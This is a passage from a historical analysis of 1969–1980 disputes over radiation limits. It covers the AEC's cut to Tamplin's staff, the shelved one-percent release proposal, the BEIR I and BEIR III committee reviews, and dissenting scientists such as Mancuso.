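The AEC and Livermore denied punishing anyone. They said that every national laboratory had suffered budget cuts that year and that Tamplin's work had a low priority. Batzel said that seven of the staff had moved by mutual agreement and that the laboratory had reassigned three more because their work no longer justified support, which accounts for ten of the eleven. In a longer reply for Holifield, the AEC conceded that the transfers might look like reprisal but said they hardly affected the two men's work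 on radiation standards, which relied on published literature. This defence is odd because, if true, it means the cut left Tamplin free to go on criticising the AEC and took away the rest of his job, such as estimating the doses of radioactive iodine that children had received from bomb tests.

The official explanation is hard to accept, both because of the size of the cut and because it fell on Tamplin. Gofman had written the abusive letters, and Tamplin was the milder of the two in public, so if the managers had wanted to punish abuse, they should have chosen Gofman. But Tamplin was an easier target because he had no professorship to fall back on.

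Muskie told Seaborg that the AEC's reply did not look like an unbiased review, and asked the American Association for the Advancement of Science to investigate. Walker records the request but no result. Gofman recalled that the AEC's inspector general looked into the matter and found no evidence of harassment, but the inspector general worked for the accused agency.

### How the two men left

Neither man was fired. Gofman was by then studying chromosomes and cancer at Livermore, with about $250,000 a year in funding. He said Batzel told him in 1972 that the AEC had asked the laboratory to withdraw the money the previous year, and that the laboratory had refused because it thought the work was good. By Gofman's account, the AEC was now threatening to deduct the same sum from Livermore's budget unless the laboratory ended his funding, and the deduction would mean that thirteen other people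 lost their jobs.

Gofman did not want others to pay for his dispute, so he asked the National Cancer Institute for the money. Its director sounded encouraging, but a deputy later wrote that the work was outside the institute's main interests. Gofman closed his programme and went back to the University of California at Berkeley, which had promised in 1962 that he could return to full-time teaching and research. He later thought he should have taken the case to the university's academic senate, a body of professors independent of the AEC.

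Gofman therefore moved to Berkeley in 1972 or early 1973. His 2007 Los Angeles Times obituary, *John Gofman, 88; physicist warned about radiation risks*, dates his formal retirement to 1973. When Tamplin left is less certain. Totter told his U.S. Department of Energy interviewers that Batzel "slowly got rid of both of them", and the transcript adds "by 1972" in square brackets.

### Four accounts and their authors' interests

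The Department of Energy, which inherited the AEC's laboratories, published both oral histories without favoring either. Its editors' notes to another interview, *Radiation Biologist Marvin Goldman, Ph.D*, refer readers to Gofman for his version and to Totter for "a conflicting view". Walker and Calabrese, who wrote later histories, have interests of their own.

| Account | Author's interest | On the treatment of the two men | On their science |
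|---|---|---|---|
| Walker | Employed by the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which took over the AEC's regulatory work; says it placed no restrictions on him | The cut to Tamplin's staff was retaliation | Implausible estimates, presented as certain |
| Gofman's U.S. Department of Energy interview | Defending his own record, and had recently sought a public apology | Punishment for doing the job the AEC gave him | Correct |
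| Totter's U.S. Department of Energy interview | A party to the quarrel, who controlled the funding | He wanted Tamplin off responsible work and Gofman replaced | Made without real knowledge of how the standards were set |
| Calabrese | Campaigns against the linear no-threshold model | The AEC forced out two courageous men | Badly flawed, but politically successful |

Walker calls the cut "retaliatory in intent and effect". This finding carries the most weight because he had access to the agency's records and ruled against it even though its successor employed him. His description of the estimates as "implausible" needs more care, because it fits them as forecasts for nuclear power better than it fits the first estimate of what the legal limit allowed.

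Calabrese agrees with much of Gofman's story, but this is weak confirmation because he takes many of the laboratory scenes from Gofman's recollections. He also writes that Tamplin found Sternglass's estimate of infant deaths overstated about tenfold, but the two totals he gives, roughly 400,000 and 4,000, differ a hundredfold. Gofman misremembered a figure too, telling the interviewers that Tamplin had lost thirteen people when the figure at the time was eleven.

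The two oral histories contain the most direct evidence about motive, but neither is conclusive. Totter said he told Batzel that he did not want Tamplin doing any responsible work because he could not trust his judgment. He described Batzel as "then chief at Livermore", but May was still chief in the summer of 1970. If Totter remembered the title correctly, the conversation took place after Tamplin had lost his group, so it cannot explain the staff cut. In 1995 Totter still kept photographs of Gofman and Tamplin on his wall to remind him, he said, "who you can and who you can't trust".

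Gofman's evidence comes from a telephone call in 1994, when he asked Seaborg for a public apology. Gofman recalled that Seaborg told him other commissioners had wanted to do worse, and then said, "I opted for lesser sanctions." Only Gofman reports the remark, but if Seaborg used those words, the commissioners had discussed penalties and chosen some, which the AEC denied in 1970.

Walker could not establish whether the commissioners voted for the cut or officials arranged it informally. Even a written order might not reveal the motive, since a manager under attack for a year may sincerely come to think his critic's work is poor. An assessment of Tamplin's group from before August 1969 would be better evidence. Totter said that the Livermore programme had disappointed headquarters from its early years, but he described most of its scientists as pretty good and some as excellent, and he did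 not single out Tamplin's group as weak. In 1970, when the AEC most needed to show that Tamplin's work no longer deserved support, it did not, in Walker's judgment, "even try very hard to do so".

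## How the Atomic Energy Commission shelved its own staff's tighter limits

Gofman and Tamplin asked in October 1969 for a radiation limit ten times lower. By then the AEC's own regulatory staff had proposed a hundredfold cut in the radioactivity that power reactors could release into water. The commissioners rejected it six days before the two men spoke in San Francisco. Neither the proposal nor the vote was public.

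The staff's first proposal was much milder. Forrest Western, a physicist who directed the AEC's Division of Radiation Protection Standards, drafted two changes in July 1968. The AEC already limited the average dose to population groups from radioactive material inside the body. Western wanted the yearly average limit of 170 millirem (0.17 rem) to cover external radiation as well. He also wanted to warn the industry that it might have to keep releases "as low as practicable", as the Federal Radiation Council advised. He was concerned about the combined radiation from all sources in the years ahead, including more reactors, colour televisions, air travel and the AEC's own plans to dig harbours with nuclear explosives.

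Walker reports that seven of the eleven power reactors running in 1968 released less than 3 percent of the radioactivity they were allowed to put into water, and nine released less than 1 percent of their allowance for gases. Releases were this low even though the AEC calculated doses as if somebody stood at the plant boundary day and night all year. Western could argue from this record that a tighter rule would cost little. Milton Shaw, who ran the AEC's reactor development, doubted that one was necessary and asked for a "thorough assessment of the need" first.

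### The Monticello permit

Northern States Power was building a reactor at Monticello, on the Mississippi about 35 miles northwest of Minneapolis, and applied for a state permit to discharge its waste. At a hearing in February 1968, a spokesman for the mayor of Minneapolis and two University of Minnesota scientists objected. One of the scientists, Dean Abrahamson, later brought Tamplin into the campaign. The new Minnesota Pollution Control Agency could not judge the competing claims, so it hired Ernest Tsivoglou, a professor of sanitary engineering who had challenged the AEC over radioactivity in the Columbia River.

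Tsivoglou's report of January 1969 was moderate. He thought people in Minnesota tended to exaggerate the danger of radiation compared with other pollutants, and he credited the national and international bodies with "a quite cautious policy". But he wanted the risk kept to a minimum where this made no unreasonable demands on the industry. He recommended limiting each individual's dose to 170 millirem a year instead of 500, and Monticello's releases to about 2 or 3 percent of what the AEC allowed. Northern States expected to stay within 1 percent in normal operation, but it objected to a fixed limit because concentrations would rise when the river was low, which might force the plant to shut down.

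The state agency adopted Tsivoglou's limits on 12 May 1969. An audience of about two hundred shouted angrily at the decision and gave a standing ovation to the one board member who voted against the permit. That member wanted to wait until "all doubts are erased".

The AEC held that Minnesota had no power to set such limits. One of the state's own lawyers had advised in January 1969 that there was "no concurrent state-federal jurisdiction", according to a chronology that the Atomic Energy Commission (1970) prepared for Congress. Seaborg also attacked the limits on their merits. He wrote to the governor, Harold LeVander, that they could be "unduly burdensome without making a meaningful contribution" to health and safety. That same spring, his regulatory staff had drafted limits for power reactors that were stricter than Minnesota's.

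Northern States sued in August. The AEC wanted the Justice Department to join the case, but the White House disliked opposing a state's right to set its own standards. A White House energy adviser thought the AEC would eventually lose such a fight, and perhaps deserved to. When the utility tried to negotiate a settlement, the AEC urged it to hold out for a ruling. But Northern States needed to open its plant, so in February 1970 it agreed to obey the state's limits while its lawsuit continued.

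The AEC's side won in court. A federal district judge ruled for the utility in December 1970, and an appeals court agreed by two votes to one. Matthes (1971), in *Northern States Power Company, Appellee, v. the State of Minnesota*, wrote for the majority that Congress had given the AEC the task of balancing industrial progress against safety, and that states with their own limits might be "so overprotective" that they stifled nuclear power. The dissenting judge pointed out that no clause in the Atomic Energy Act made federal control of these releases exclusive. In 1959 an AEC lawyer had told Congress that the agency preferred to let the courts decide the exact boundary between federal and state authority. The Supreme Court affirmed the decision on 3 April 1972 (Environmental Law Reporter, 1972). The courts decided who could set the limit without considering whether it was low enough. Their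 rulings closed a route critics had just used to obtain a lower one.

### The one-percent proposal

Western and his deputy, Lester Rogers, wrote their tougher draft in March 1969, a few weeks after Tsivoglou's report. The draft cut the limit on radioactivity in reactor water to 1 percent of the existing one, and a later version cut the limit for gases to 10 percent. The staff argued that reactors could meet these limits without great difficulty or expense, and that the AEC was in the "undesirable position" of approving far larger releases than anyone needed. Walker infers from the timing that they also hoped to quiet the critics in Minnesota.

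Theos Thompson, a nuclear engineer from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology who had become a commissioner in June, led the opposition. He saw no "clear and present danger" that called for haste, since nobody had demonstrated harm at the existing limits. He argued that a plant with a temporary fault would lose the margin that let it keep generating electricity, and that inspectors would struggle to enforce limits too low to measure. He also expected the tighter limits to spread from power reactors to uranium mines, reprocessing plants and the programme of peaceful nuclear explosions, which he wanted to protect.

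Other parts of the AEC had similar fears. The division that made plutonium and tritium for weapons predicted that tighter limits would bring major expenses with no gain in safety. The division for peaceful nuclear explosions thought they could end its programme, and the naval reactors division was "emphatically" opposed. The AEC was both the regulator and a large producer of radioactive waste, so offices that might have to pay for a lower limit were advising on whether to adopt it.

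These divisions also warned that a change would be, "in effect, an assertion that these limits are hazardous". A reduction did not have to imply this, because the Federal Radiation Council had described its limits as a balance of risk and benefit, which can shift when cleaner equipment becomes cheap, even if scientists learn nothing new about cancer. But the AEC had spent years assuring the public that the existing limits were safe, so many people would see a reduction as an admission that they were not.

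On 23 October 1969 the commissioners unanimously chose the milder alternative of adding the words "as low as practicable" and leaving the numerical limits unchanged.

Five days later the Joint Committee opened hearings on the environmental effects of power plants. A committee staff member had noted that the hearings had "un-announced objectives", including showing that federal agencies regulated nuclear power conservatively. The commissioners testified that the limits gave the public a large margin of safety, but did not mention that they had just decided to amend the rules. Congressman Craig Hosmer asked Thompson why the AEC could not tighten the limits if the margin was so large. Thompson, Commissioner Ramey and Shaw all tried to answer, and Hosmer eventually gave up. None of them told him that the AEC's regulators had proposed tighter limits, or that the AEC had refused partly because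 of the weapons and explosives programmes.

### Approval and retreat

The Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, the AEC's panel of reactor safety experts, reopened the question. Its environmental subcommittee asked what "as low as practicable" meant, and its acting chairman, Joseph Hendrie, thought the existing limits "too high to be justified". Seaborg came to accept numerical cuts. The staff now proposed the low figures as *design objectives*, levels that a plant should be built to meet in normal operation, and the old limits remained the legal maximum. A plant could temporarily exceed its objective without having to close, which answered one of Thompson's objections.

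Commissioner Wilfrid Johnson still worried that the public would treat any published number as the point where danger began. The staff therefore replaced the single figures with ranges of 1 to 2 percent of the existing limits for water and 3 to 6 percent for gases. On 20 February 1970 the commissioners approved the ranges, with only Thompson opposed.

The approval lasted six days. Holifield and Hosmer at first seemed willing to accept the change, but the Joint Committee's staff warned that the objectives would become requirements that the AEC could never relax. On 26 February Holifield told Seaborg and Ramey that the AEC would be letting down the committee, which had worked hard to defend the existing standards. He said he would stop supporting the agency in Congress on any other matter if it went ahead, and the AEC took the numbers out.

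Holifield did have reason to complain, because he had held hearings to vouch for limits that the AEC would tighten within four months. If the commissioners had told his committee in October that their own regulators thought the limits were too loose, he would have had less to retract in February.

On 27 March 1970 Ramey announced a rule that required plants to keep releases "as low as practicable", applicants to explain how they would do so, and operators to report their releases twice a year. Because it included no numbers, Walker notes, the rule was formally weaker than Western's modest draft of 1968. One critic called it "changing a comma in the rules". Although the rule did not lower the limits, LeVander said it "appears an admission that the AEC regulations have not been realistic", the kind of admission the AEC's divisions had feared.

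### The numbers return

The industry itself helped to revive numerical objectives. Of the eighty public comments on the new wording, twenty-five asked for them, and nineteen of those came from utilities and equipment makers. Westinghouse warned that the wording was too vague for engineers to design to and would lead to disputes and delays. The AEC put the wording into force in January 1971, and its staff began working on the figures.

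In June 1971 the AEC proposed a design objective of about 5 millirem a year for a person at the plant boundary, 1 percent of the legal limit of 500. It also proposed the collective-dose goal of 400 person-rem. Holifield again threatened to withdraw his support, but this time the commissioners went ahead. Seaborg wrote that they had to because "the force of the argument is so great." He also feared that the new Environmental Protection Agency, which had taken over the Federal Radiation Council's work, would announce lower limits first and take the credit.

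Walker calls this in effect a hundredfold cut, much more than the tenfold cut Gofman and Tamplin had first requested. The comparison somewhat overstates how far the AEC went, because the two cuts applied to different things. A tenfold cut would have limited the population's average dose from nearly all man-made sources combined to 17 millirem. The AEC's 5 millirem was a target for one site. The legal limit stayed at 500 millirem, and the AEC planned to step in only when a plant's releases were heading for four to eight times the target.

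Gofman had no doubt that nuclear programmes would eventually add up to 170 millirem "as long as the numbers are still on the books." At 5 millirem a site, a person would have to live at the boundary of 34 sites at once to receive that much, so his prediction assumed that the AEC would not hold plants to their targets or would let other nuclear facilities make up the difference. Many critics did expect weak enforcement, and some objected that the proposal covered only light-water power reactors, the ordinary American type. But Tamplin called it "a step in the right direction", and several prominent environmentalists welcomed it. A committee of the Health Physics Society complained that such strict figures would "create a psychology of disbelief" in every higher limit.

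The final rule took four more years and 4,172 pages of hearing transcript. The AEC no longer existed by then, and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Opinion of the Commission* set out the rule in 1975. For each reactor, the design objectives for whole-body dose were 3 millirem a year from liquids and 5 from gases. The 1971 proposal had applied to a whole site, so the allowance for gases at a site with two reactors could rise from 5 millirem to 10, though the commissioners expected shared equipment to keep the actual dose lower. They also raised the objective for radioactive iodine from 5 millirem to 15, on evidence that plants could not practicably hold the dose from milk to 5.

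Plants also had to add any proven equipment that reduced the collective dose within fifty miles at a cost of less than $1,000 per person-rem. Published values for avoiding a person-rem ran from about $10 to $980, and the commissioners chose $1,000 as a cautious interim figure. Under the BEIR I estimates of 115 to 621 deaths per million person-rem, that equals $1.6 million to $8.7 million for each death avoided. The commissioners acknowledged that the choice involved "aesthetic, moral, and human values", which the earlier arguments about safe limits had tended to hide.

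The Nuclear Regulatory Commission insisted that the new figures were not radiation protection standards and left the 500 millirem limit in place. It also told its staff to replace "practicable" with "reasonably achievable", the ALARA wording that a current proposal would drop.

### Would earlier openness have prevented the break?

Walker thinks a prompt revision "might have arrested the rising level of criticism", and that the AEC instead moved "slowly and grudgingly". But he says the figures Holifield blocked might not have been received any more warmly.

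Minnesota's experience gives good reason to doubt that tighter limits would have satisfied opponents. Early in 1969, some of Monticello's opponents wanted zero releases and found Tsivoglou's report disappointing. When the state then openly did what the AEC would not, and cut permitted releases to a few percent of the AEC's limit, the audience jeered. In 1970, Gofman and Tamplin went from demanding a tenfold cut to demanding a limit of zero. No regulator could have set that limit and still licensed the reactors then available.

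But Gofman and Tamplin asked for a larger cut only after the AEC had publicly rejected their smaller one. In late 1969 AEC staff replied that the two scientists had made no case for revising the standards. According to Walker, the officials who wrote this reply seem not to have known that the regulatory staff wanted cuts at least as deep. If the AEC had published Western's March draft that summer, it could hardly have given such an answer. Gofman and Tamplin would have been supporting their employer's proposal while disputing how many cancers it would prevent.

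Publishing the tighter limits would probably have narrowed the dispute over limits without ending Tamplin's quarrel with the commission. He already disagreed with Totter about fallout deaths, and a lower limit would not have made it easier for him to forgive the editing of his paper or the loss of his staff.

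## How expert committees settled part of the dispute and split over the rest

Inside the AEC, Gofman and Tamplin could take their cancer estimates only to officials who had already rejected them or would not intervene. An independent committee can avoid this problem because outsiders judge the evidence, rather than the employer or the dissenter. The National Academy of Sciences, a private body that advises the US government, ran two such reviews of radiation risk in the 1970s, known as BEIR I and BEIR III. (BEIR II was about weighing costs against benefits.) Every member of the BEIR I committee approved the substance of its report, but members of the BEIR III committee argued with each other in front of the press.

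### BEIR I

The Federal Radiation Council asked for the first review early in 1970. The council had issued the 0.17 rem guide and had a stake in defending it, and the AEC's chairman was a member. But the National Research Council's *Effects on Populations of Exposure to Low Levels of Ionizing Radiation* (1972) records that the contract called for the Academy to work "independently and not as an agent of the Government", pick its own experts and recommend a scientific basis for estimating risk.

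The Academy enlarged an advisory committee it had set up in 1964 and gave it the job. The committee listed three reasons for the review: nobody had done a full one since the Academy's reports of the late 1950s and early 1960s, nuclear power raised new questions, and critics were alleging in the media and before Congress that the guides were inadequate. Calabrese mentions only the last reason, and says the Academy formed the committee to test Gofman and Tamplin's claims. That overstates their part, but the timing suggests they did much to prompt the review.

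The main committee had twenty members, most of them university biologists and physicians. One was Victor Bond of Brookhaven, who had complained of Gofman and Tamplin's "fictitious dose". Neither Gofman nor Tamplin was on the committee or among the fourteen people whom the National Research Council, the Academy's operating arm, thanked for meeting with the subcommittees. Those fourteen included Lester Rogers, who had helped to draft the AEC's shelved one-percent proposal, and Alice Stewart.

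The committee therefore judged the two dissenters on their publications, in an appendix on "viewpoints on record". Stewart and Brian MacMahon, a consultant to the committee, had separately studied children whose mothers had X-rays during pregnancy. According to the chapter from National Academies Press, their data supported Gofman and Tamplin's figure for exposure in the womb, a 50 percent rise in cancer deaths per rad. The committee added that the data should not be rejected just because there was no conclusive proof that X-rays were the cause. But it rejected Gofman and Tamplin's use of a single doubling dose for all cancers, and with it their totals of 32,000 and 104,000 deaths a year.

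The *Summary and Recommendations* that opens the National Academies' 1972 report gives about 6,000 cancer deaths as the most likely toll from 0.17 rem a year. The limit had been based on genetic risk, on the assumption that cancer mattered much less at such doses. The committee wrote that nobody who used the linear model could still assume this, which had been Gofman and Tamplin's main point.

It then called the 0.17 rem (170 millirem) guide "unnecessarily high", mostly because the guide allowed a risk that nobody had to take. It expected all man-made sources except medicine to give the average American no more than a few millirem a year over the next few decades.

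The committee agreed with the dissenters that the limit permitted thousands of deaths and should be lowered. It also agreed with the AEC that nuclear power would never deliver a dose as high as the limit. It expected the industry to add less than 1 millirem a year to the average dose, provided that plants performed as designed, operators managed their waste, and there was no catastrophic accident or theft of fuel. If deaths rise in proportion to dose, as the committee assumed, 1 millirem a year to everyone would cause about 35 deaths a year (6,000 divided by 170). That is a tiny fraction of 32,000, but well above the "less than one" that Commissioner Thompson had claimed.

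Bond's approval is the best evidence that the committee narrowed the dispute. He had publicly put the toll of 0.17 rem at no more than 3,400, but he approved a report whose most likely figure was nearly double that. Members endorsed the report's substance and "not necessarily each specific detail", so he may still have doubted the number. Even so, he and the AEC's critics now had a common figure to argue from.

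BEIR I came too late to help Gofman and Tamplin. It appeared in November 1972, more than two years after Tamplin lost his staff, and the Academy had no say over how a laboratory treated its employees. The report did influence regulators. William Mills, who directed radiation standards at the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), told *Baltimore Sun* reporter Knudson (1980) that his office had made "great use" of it in setting standards for nuclear power plants.

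### BEIR III and the press conference

In the autumn of 1976 the EPA asked the Academy to update BEIR I, and in the contract it specifically asked about theories in which the dose-response curve bends. BEIR I had drawn its straight line for practical reasons, and the Institute of Medicine later remarked that the report had not dealt with the shape of the curve.

The new committee did not properly deal with it either. Its first chairman left in July 1977 to run the National Cancer Institute, and Edward Radford, an epidemiologist who had served on BEIR I, replaced him. That October the subcommittee on cancer voted to use the linear model for every cancer except leukaemia. Radford later wrote in the National Research Council's *The Effects on Populations of Exposure to Low Levels of Ionizing Radiation* (1980) that Academy staff wanted the report finished in 1978, so he decided not to spend meetings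 on the scientific basis of conclusions that matched BEIR I's. By his account, the members argued at length about how to read the data from the Japanese bomb survivors but never discussed in detail which model to believe.

Harald Rossi, a radiation physicist at Columbia University, was the member who most needed that discussion. He thought that the cancer risk from X-rays and gamma rays rose with the square of the dose, which would make small doses almost harmless. The Academy approved the draft in April 1979 and presented it to a large press conference on 2 May, five weeks after the accident at the Three Mile Island reactor. Radford gave the committee's findings. Rossi then gave much lower estimates and said that other members were beginning to accept them. Radford took the microphone and challenged him to a debate.

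Philip Handler, the Academy's president, was at the back of the hall. He told Knudson that he did not mind controversy in public but was appalled because Radford and Rossi "had had all this time to thrash it out in the committee room". Radford said they had failed to resolve it there, that Rossi would agree to something and deny it ten months later, and that "doing things behind closed doors like a club is wrong".

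Handler stopped distribution of the report and appointed seven members to rewrite the cancer section. He left out both Radford and Rossi, hoping to end the polarization. By August 1979, he said, Rossi's supposed minority view "was really the majority view, if you count noses". He also told Knudson that a committee could not find truth by voting. Both remarks are defensible, but they are hard to reconcile. If votes cannot settle the science, a shift in the majority was a poor reason to withdraw a report that the Academy had already reviewed and approved.

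### The compromise and its numbers

Albert Hilberg, the Academy's staff scientist for the committee, recalled that the seven were stuck at first between the linear and quadratic models. Jacob Fabrikant, a radiologist who led their discussions, asked whether there was a middle ground, and they settled on a linear-quadratic curve. Hilberg thought the rewrite had "simply confused the issue".

The choice had some scientific basis, though his account makes it sound like pure bargaining. If one hit on a cell's DNA can start a cancer, cancers rise in proportion to dose. If two hits have to combine, doubling the dose doubles the chance of each and so quadruples the number of cancers. If cancer can start either way, the curve is linear-quadratic, and many animal experiments had produced curves that steepened with dose. Radford's own draft had used the linear-quadratic curve for leukaemia, because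 many leukaemias involve rearranged chromosomes, which require two breaks.

Fabrikant (1980), in *The Biological Effects of Ionizing Radiation*, listed each model's predictions for a million Americans of all ages who each received a single dose of 10 rads, about 10 rem. Without the dose, about 164,000 of them would die of cancer. The range in each row comes from two ways of projecting the risk beyond the years researchers had observed.

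| Model | Favoured by | Extra cancer deaths per million people | Increase in cancer deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | Radford | 1,671 to 5,014 | 1.0 to 3.1% |
| Linear-quadratic | Most of the committee | 766 to 2,255 | 0.47 to 1.4% |
| Quadratic | Rossi | 95 to 276 | 0.06 to 0.17% |

The linear estimates are about 18 times the quadratic ones, and the ratio grows as the dose falls. At a tenth of the dose, the linear estimate falls to a tenth and the quadratic estimate to a hundredth, so the ratio is about 180. At 0.17 rad it would be about 1,000. The compromise estimate was a little under half the linear one.

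The committee gave no estimates for single doses below 10 rads, or for continuous exposure below 1 rad a year, nearly six times the limit that Gofman and Tamplin had attacked. It wrote that it did not know whether doses of about 0.1 rad a year were harmful. Some members thought calculations at such doses were worthless and others thought them reliable, and Fabrikant says they never settled the matter satisfactorily. BEIR I had published estimated deaths for exactly this range in 1972, so regulators got less guidance in 1980 on the possible effects of 0.17 rem a year.

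### What the dissents added

The Academy published BEIR III in July 1980 with Radford's 28-page dissent and Rossi's six-page one. Nobody edited or reviewed either dissent, and the Academy took no responsibility for them.

Rossi based his case on the Nagasaki data. The Hiroshima bomb exposed people to both neutrons and gamma rays, while the dose at Nagasaki was almost all gamma rays. Rossi plotted cancer deaths in the two cities and found no detectable excess at Nagasaki below about 300 rads, so he attributed most of the harm at Hiroshima to neutrons. He concluded that gamma rays were less dangerous than any figure in the report implied, and neutrons more dangerous. He also complained that standard-setters would choose the highest estimate out of prudence, whatever the committee preferred.

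Radford answered that there were too few Nagasaki deaths to support this conclusion. The dose groups above 200 rads included only 684 people who were over 20 at the time of the bombing. Rossi had not corrected his graph for age, and he had included data from the early 1950s, before most radiation-induced tumours could have appeared. Data from the city's register of cancer cases, as opposed to deaths, fitted a straight line. Radford also relied on about fifty studies of other irradiated groups, most of which gave similar risks per rad. But he conceded that the curve for all cancers together "remains an arbitrary choice".

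Radford and Rossi agreed on which step in the compromise was weakest. When the rewriting group fitted a linear-quadratic curve directly to deaths from solid tumours among the survivors, the linear part came to about 0.4 extra deaths per million people per year per rad. Some members found this implausibly low compared with the number of leukaemias. The group therefore took a figure for how much more harmful neutrons are than gamma rays from the leukaemia data, which raised the 0.4 to 1.4. Radford objected that leukaemia develops differently from other cancers: "The leukemia tail is still wagging the radiogenic cancer dog." Rossi wrote that the aim was to put a linear term into data that did not contain one.

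Edward Webster, a physicist who had served in the rewriting group, made the same criticism in a separate comment. He accepted the linear-quadratic model but called the adjustment arbitrary, and calculated that without it the committee's preferred estimates would be about a third as large. Charles Mays, who had counted Gofman's numerical mistakes ten years earlier, signed Webster's comment.

This is the best argument for printing dissents. A reader of the main text alone could have taken the middle estimate for the safest one. The separate statements showed that it depended on a step that members on both sides rejected, and gave enough detail for other specialists to check. But printing a dissent does not oblige anyone to answer it. Radford, whom the Academy had also shut out of the drafting, gave the fullest reply to Rossi's graph. In 1972, by contrast, the committee had examined Gofman and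 Tamplin's argument closely but given them no space to respond.

### What later committees did to the estimates

BEIR V, in 1990, estimated that a single 10-rem dose would cause about 7,900 cancer deaths per million people. BEIR VII, in 2006, estimated about 5,700, after dividing its figure for solid tumours by 1.5 because low doses, or doses delivered slowly, seemed to do somewhat less harm per rem. Both estimates are higher than the top of BEIR III's linear range and more than double the top of its preferred range. Both committees used a straight line for solid tumours and a linear-quadratic curve for leukaemia, as did the draft that Handler withdrew.

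The later committees' conclusions were much closer to Radford's than to Rossi's, though the committees had evidence that neither man had in 1979. More survivors had developed cancer, as Radford had predicted when he estimated that only about a third of the eventual excess had appeared by 1974. Physicists had also recalculated the bomb doses in the 1980s and found far fewer neutrons at Hiroshima, which removed most of Rossi's explanation for the difference between the cities. The 1980 compromise had moved the official estimate further from the one that later evidence supported.

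### What excluding the dissenters cost

Handler had a reasonable case for keeping the two men out of the drafting. They had argued for two years without result, he treated them alike, and he let each publish whatever he wanted. But excluding them had drawbacks. The final report came out fourteen months after the press conference, while the EPA waited to set limits on radioactive emissions from industry, and the committee's chairman eventually disowned the report. The full cancer subcommittee did not meet after December 1978. It reviewed the new text by post, and Radford says few members replied.

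The Academy also lost Radford, who had served on one or more of its committees for ten years. He told Knudson that he would not serve on another and no longer supported the Academy "as a means of getting at scientific truth". He had spoken officially for the Academy's review and became a critic of the Academy, even though nobody had cut his budget or censored his writing.

A better time to act was 1978, when the committee could have held a few meetings on the shape of the curve with a neutral member in the chair. Radford and Rossi might still have disagreed, but the committee would have learned how divided it was before it faced reporters. It could then have published three sets of estimates in 1979, with the arguments for each. Handler told Knudson that stating the range of uncertainty was more honest than splitting the difference.

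### Whether a committee can say what risk is acceptable

Both committees said that setting limits was not their job. In his letter sending BEIR III to the EPA, Handler explained how the agency might choose among the estimates. If social values called for caution, it could use the linear ones. If it wanted the scientists' best judgment, it could use the linear-quadratic ones, and "other considerations" might lead it to the quadratic. Handler was candid about the role of values, and how cautious to be is a political question. But his advice also invited the agency to choose an estimate of deaths to suit its policy, when the number of people a given dose kills is a question of fact, even if nobody can measure it. Mills expected the EPA to use different models for different types of radiation, and said that if it decided to depart from the report, "we will defend ourselves".

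Even those who separated the two questions had trouble keeping them apart. Fabrikant, who had led the rewriting, said in *The BEIR-III Report and Its Implications for Radiation Protection and Public Health* (1980) that the members disagreed over assumptions and interpretation, not the data. He thought advisory committees differed from one another mostly because of the public attitudes of their time. Later that year he called the setting of any permissible level "essentially an arbitrary procedure", and in the next sentence described the risks as extremely small compared with those people normally accept.

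BEIR I also made a policy judgment when it called the 0.17 rem guide unnecessarily high, yet this was its least divisive conclusion. The industry did not need a limit that high, so members could agree to reject it without agreeing on how many deaths it would cause or what a life was worth. Where a lower limit would have shut plants or ended useful medical treatment, they would have had to settle both questions, and their expertise covered only the number of deaths.

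## How dissenting specialists left and became public opponents

Gofman was still working at Livermore when he became a public opponent of nuclear power. He and Tamplin published *Poisoned Power: The Case Against Nuclear Power Plants* in 1971. According to the Los Angeles Times, he also helped found the Committee for Nuclear Responsibility, a campaign group in San Francisco, that year.

Other specialists broke with the nuclear establishment in the same decade. The last two cases in the table, both from 1976, concerned reactor safety and had little to do with dose limits.

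| Who | Trigger | Channel tried first | Employer's or funder's response | What came next |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gofman and Tamplin | Fallout deaths, then the 0.17 rem limit | The AEC officials who funded them | An edited paper, the loss of Tamplin's staff, pressure on Gofman's funding | A book, a campaign group, court testimony |
| Thomas Mancuso | Early results on Hanford workers | Refused to release them | Ended his contract in 1977 | Published a high estimate of risk |
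| Karl Morgan | Growing belief that the limits were too lax | Unclear, though he sat on the committees that set them | Disputed | Taught, and testified in over 150 cases |
| Three General Electric engineers | Reactor safety, waste and the spread of weapons | Their superiors, they said | Denied hearing any broad concern | Campaigned for a California referendum |
| Robert Pollard | Safety at the Indian Point plants | Colleagues at the NRC | Investigated after he resigned | Joined the Union of Concerned Scientists |

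### From a tenfold cut to no nuclear power

Gofman and Tamplin had asked for the limit to be cut tenfold in October 1969 and to zero in 1970. Gofman's main objection to new plants was their radioactive waste, and during the 1970s he campaigned unsuccessfully for a five-year moratorium on them. By 1979 he wanted "no future permitted for nuclear power", according to a passage reprinted in Reason's *Radiation Fantasies*. He thought it ludicrous to expect the industry ever to contain its radioactive material well enough, and he said this opinion did not depend on major accidents. In 1982 he said that licensing a plant was "licensing random premeditated murder".

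Gofman explained his reasoning to U.S. Department of Energy interviewers in 1994. He objected when officials imposed a risk on people who had not agreed to it and gained nothing from it, but not when patients or astronauts accepted a risk that somebody had honestly described to them. If every dose may kill, officials who license a plant know that somebody may die, though they cannot know who. This argument applies even to a single death, so it does not depend on whether the number is 16,000 or 32,000. It also rules out a tenfold cut in the dose limit as a compromise, since the lower limit would still permit some deaths. Gofman had moved from disputing how much risk was acceptable to believing that nobody may impose any. Few people could accept that view consistently, because coal smoke and traffic also kill people who never agreed to the risk.

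He had once held nearly the opposite view. In a 1957 speech he said that radiation from bomb tests had not been proven harmful, and he resented anyone who wanted to delay a technology without first proving it dangerous. By his own account he changed his mind soon after the speech, about five years before he took the Livermore job, and he later said the speech made him a good candidate for a Nuremberg trial. He recalled that in 1962 he told the laboratory's director that he did not trust the AEC, and warned AEC officials that he would not keep quiet about hazards to the public. Seaborg replied that all they wanted was the truth.

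These are memories from more than thirty years later, and the quarrel may have coloured them. But if they are roughly right, the AEC's treatment of Gofman confirmed a distrust he already had. Tamplin, too, had called for a halt to new plants in December 1969, about half a year before the news that he had lost his staff. He later worked for an environmental group, the Natural Resources Defense Council, and was there in 1976–77 according to the catalogue entry for Wellcome Collection's *MSK I*. That file holds letters about another disputed study, of workers at Hanford.

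### Mancuso's contract and the Hanford workers

In 1964 the AEC contracted with the University of Pittsburgh for Thomas Mancuso to study how low doses of radiation affected workers at government plants, including Hanford in Washington State, which made plutonium for weapons. Ten years later another researcher reported an excess of cancers among Hanford workers. Mancuso said that officials wanted to use his preliminary findings to refute this report, and that they ended his contract because he refused to release the findings. The officials said he had produced nothing fit to publish.

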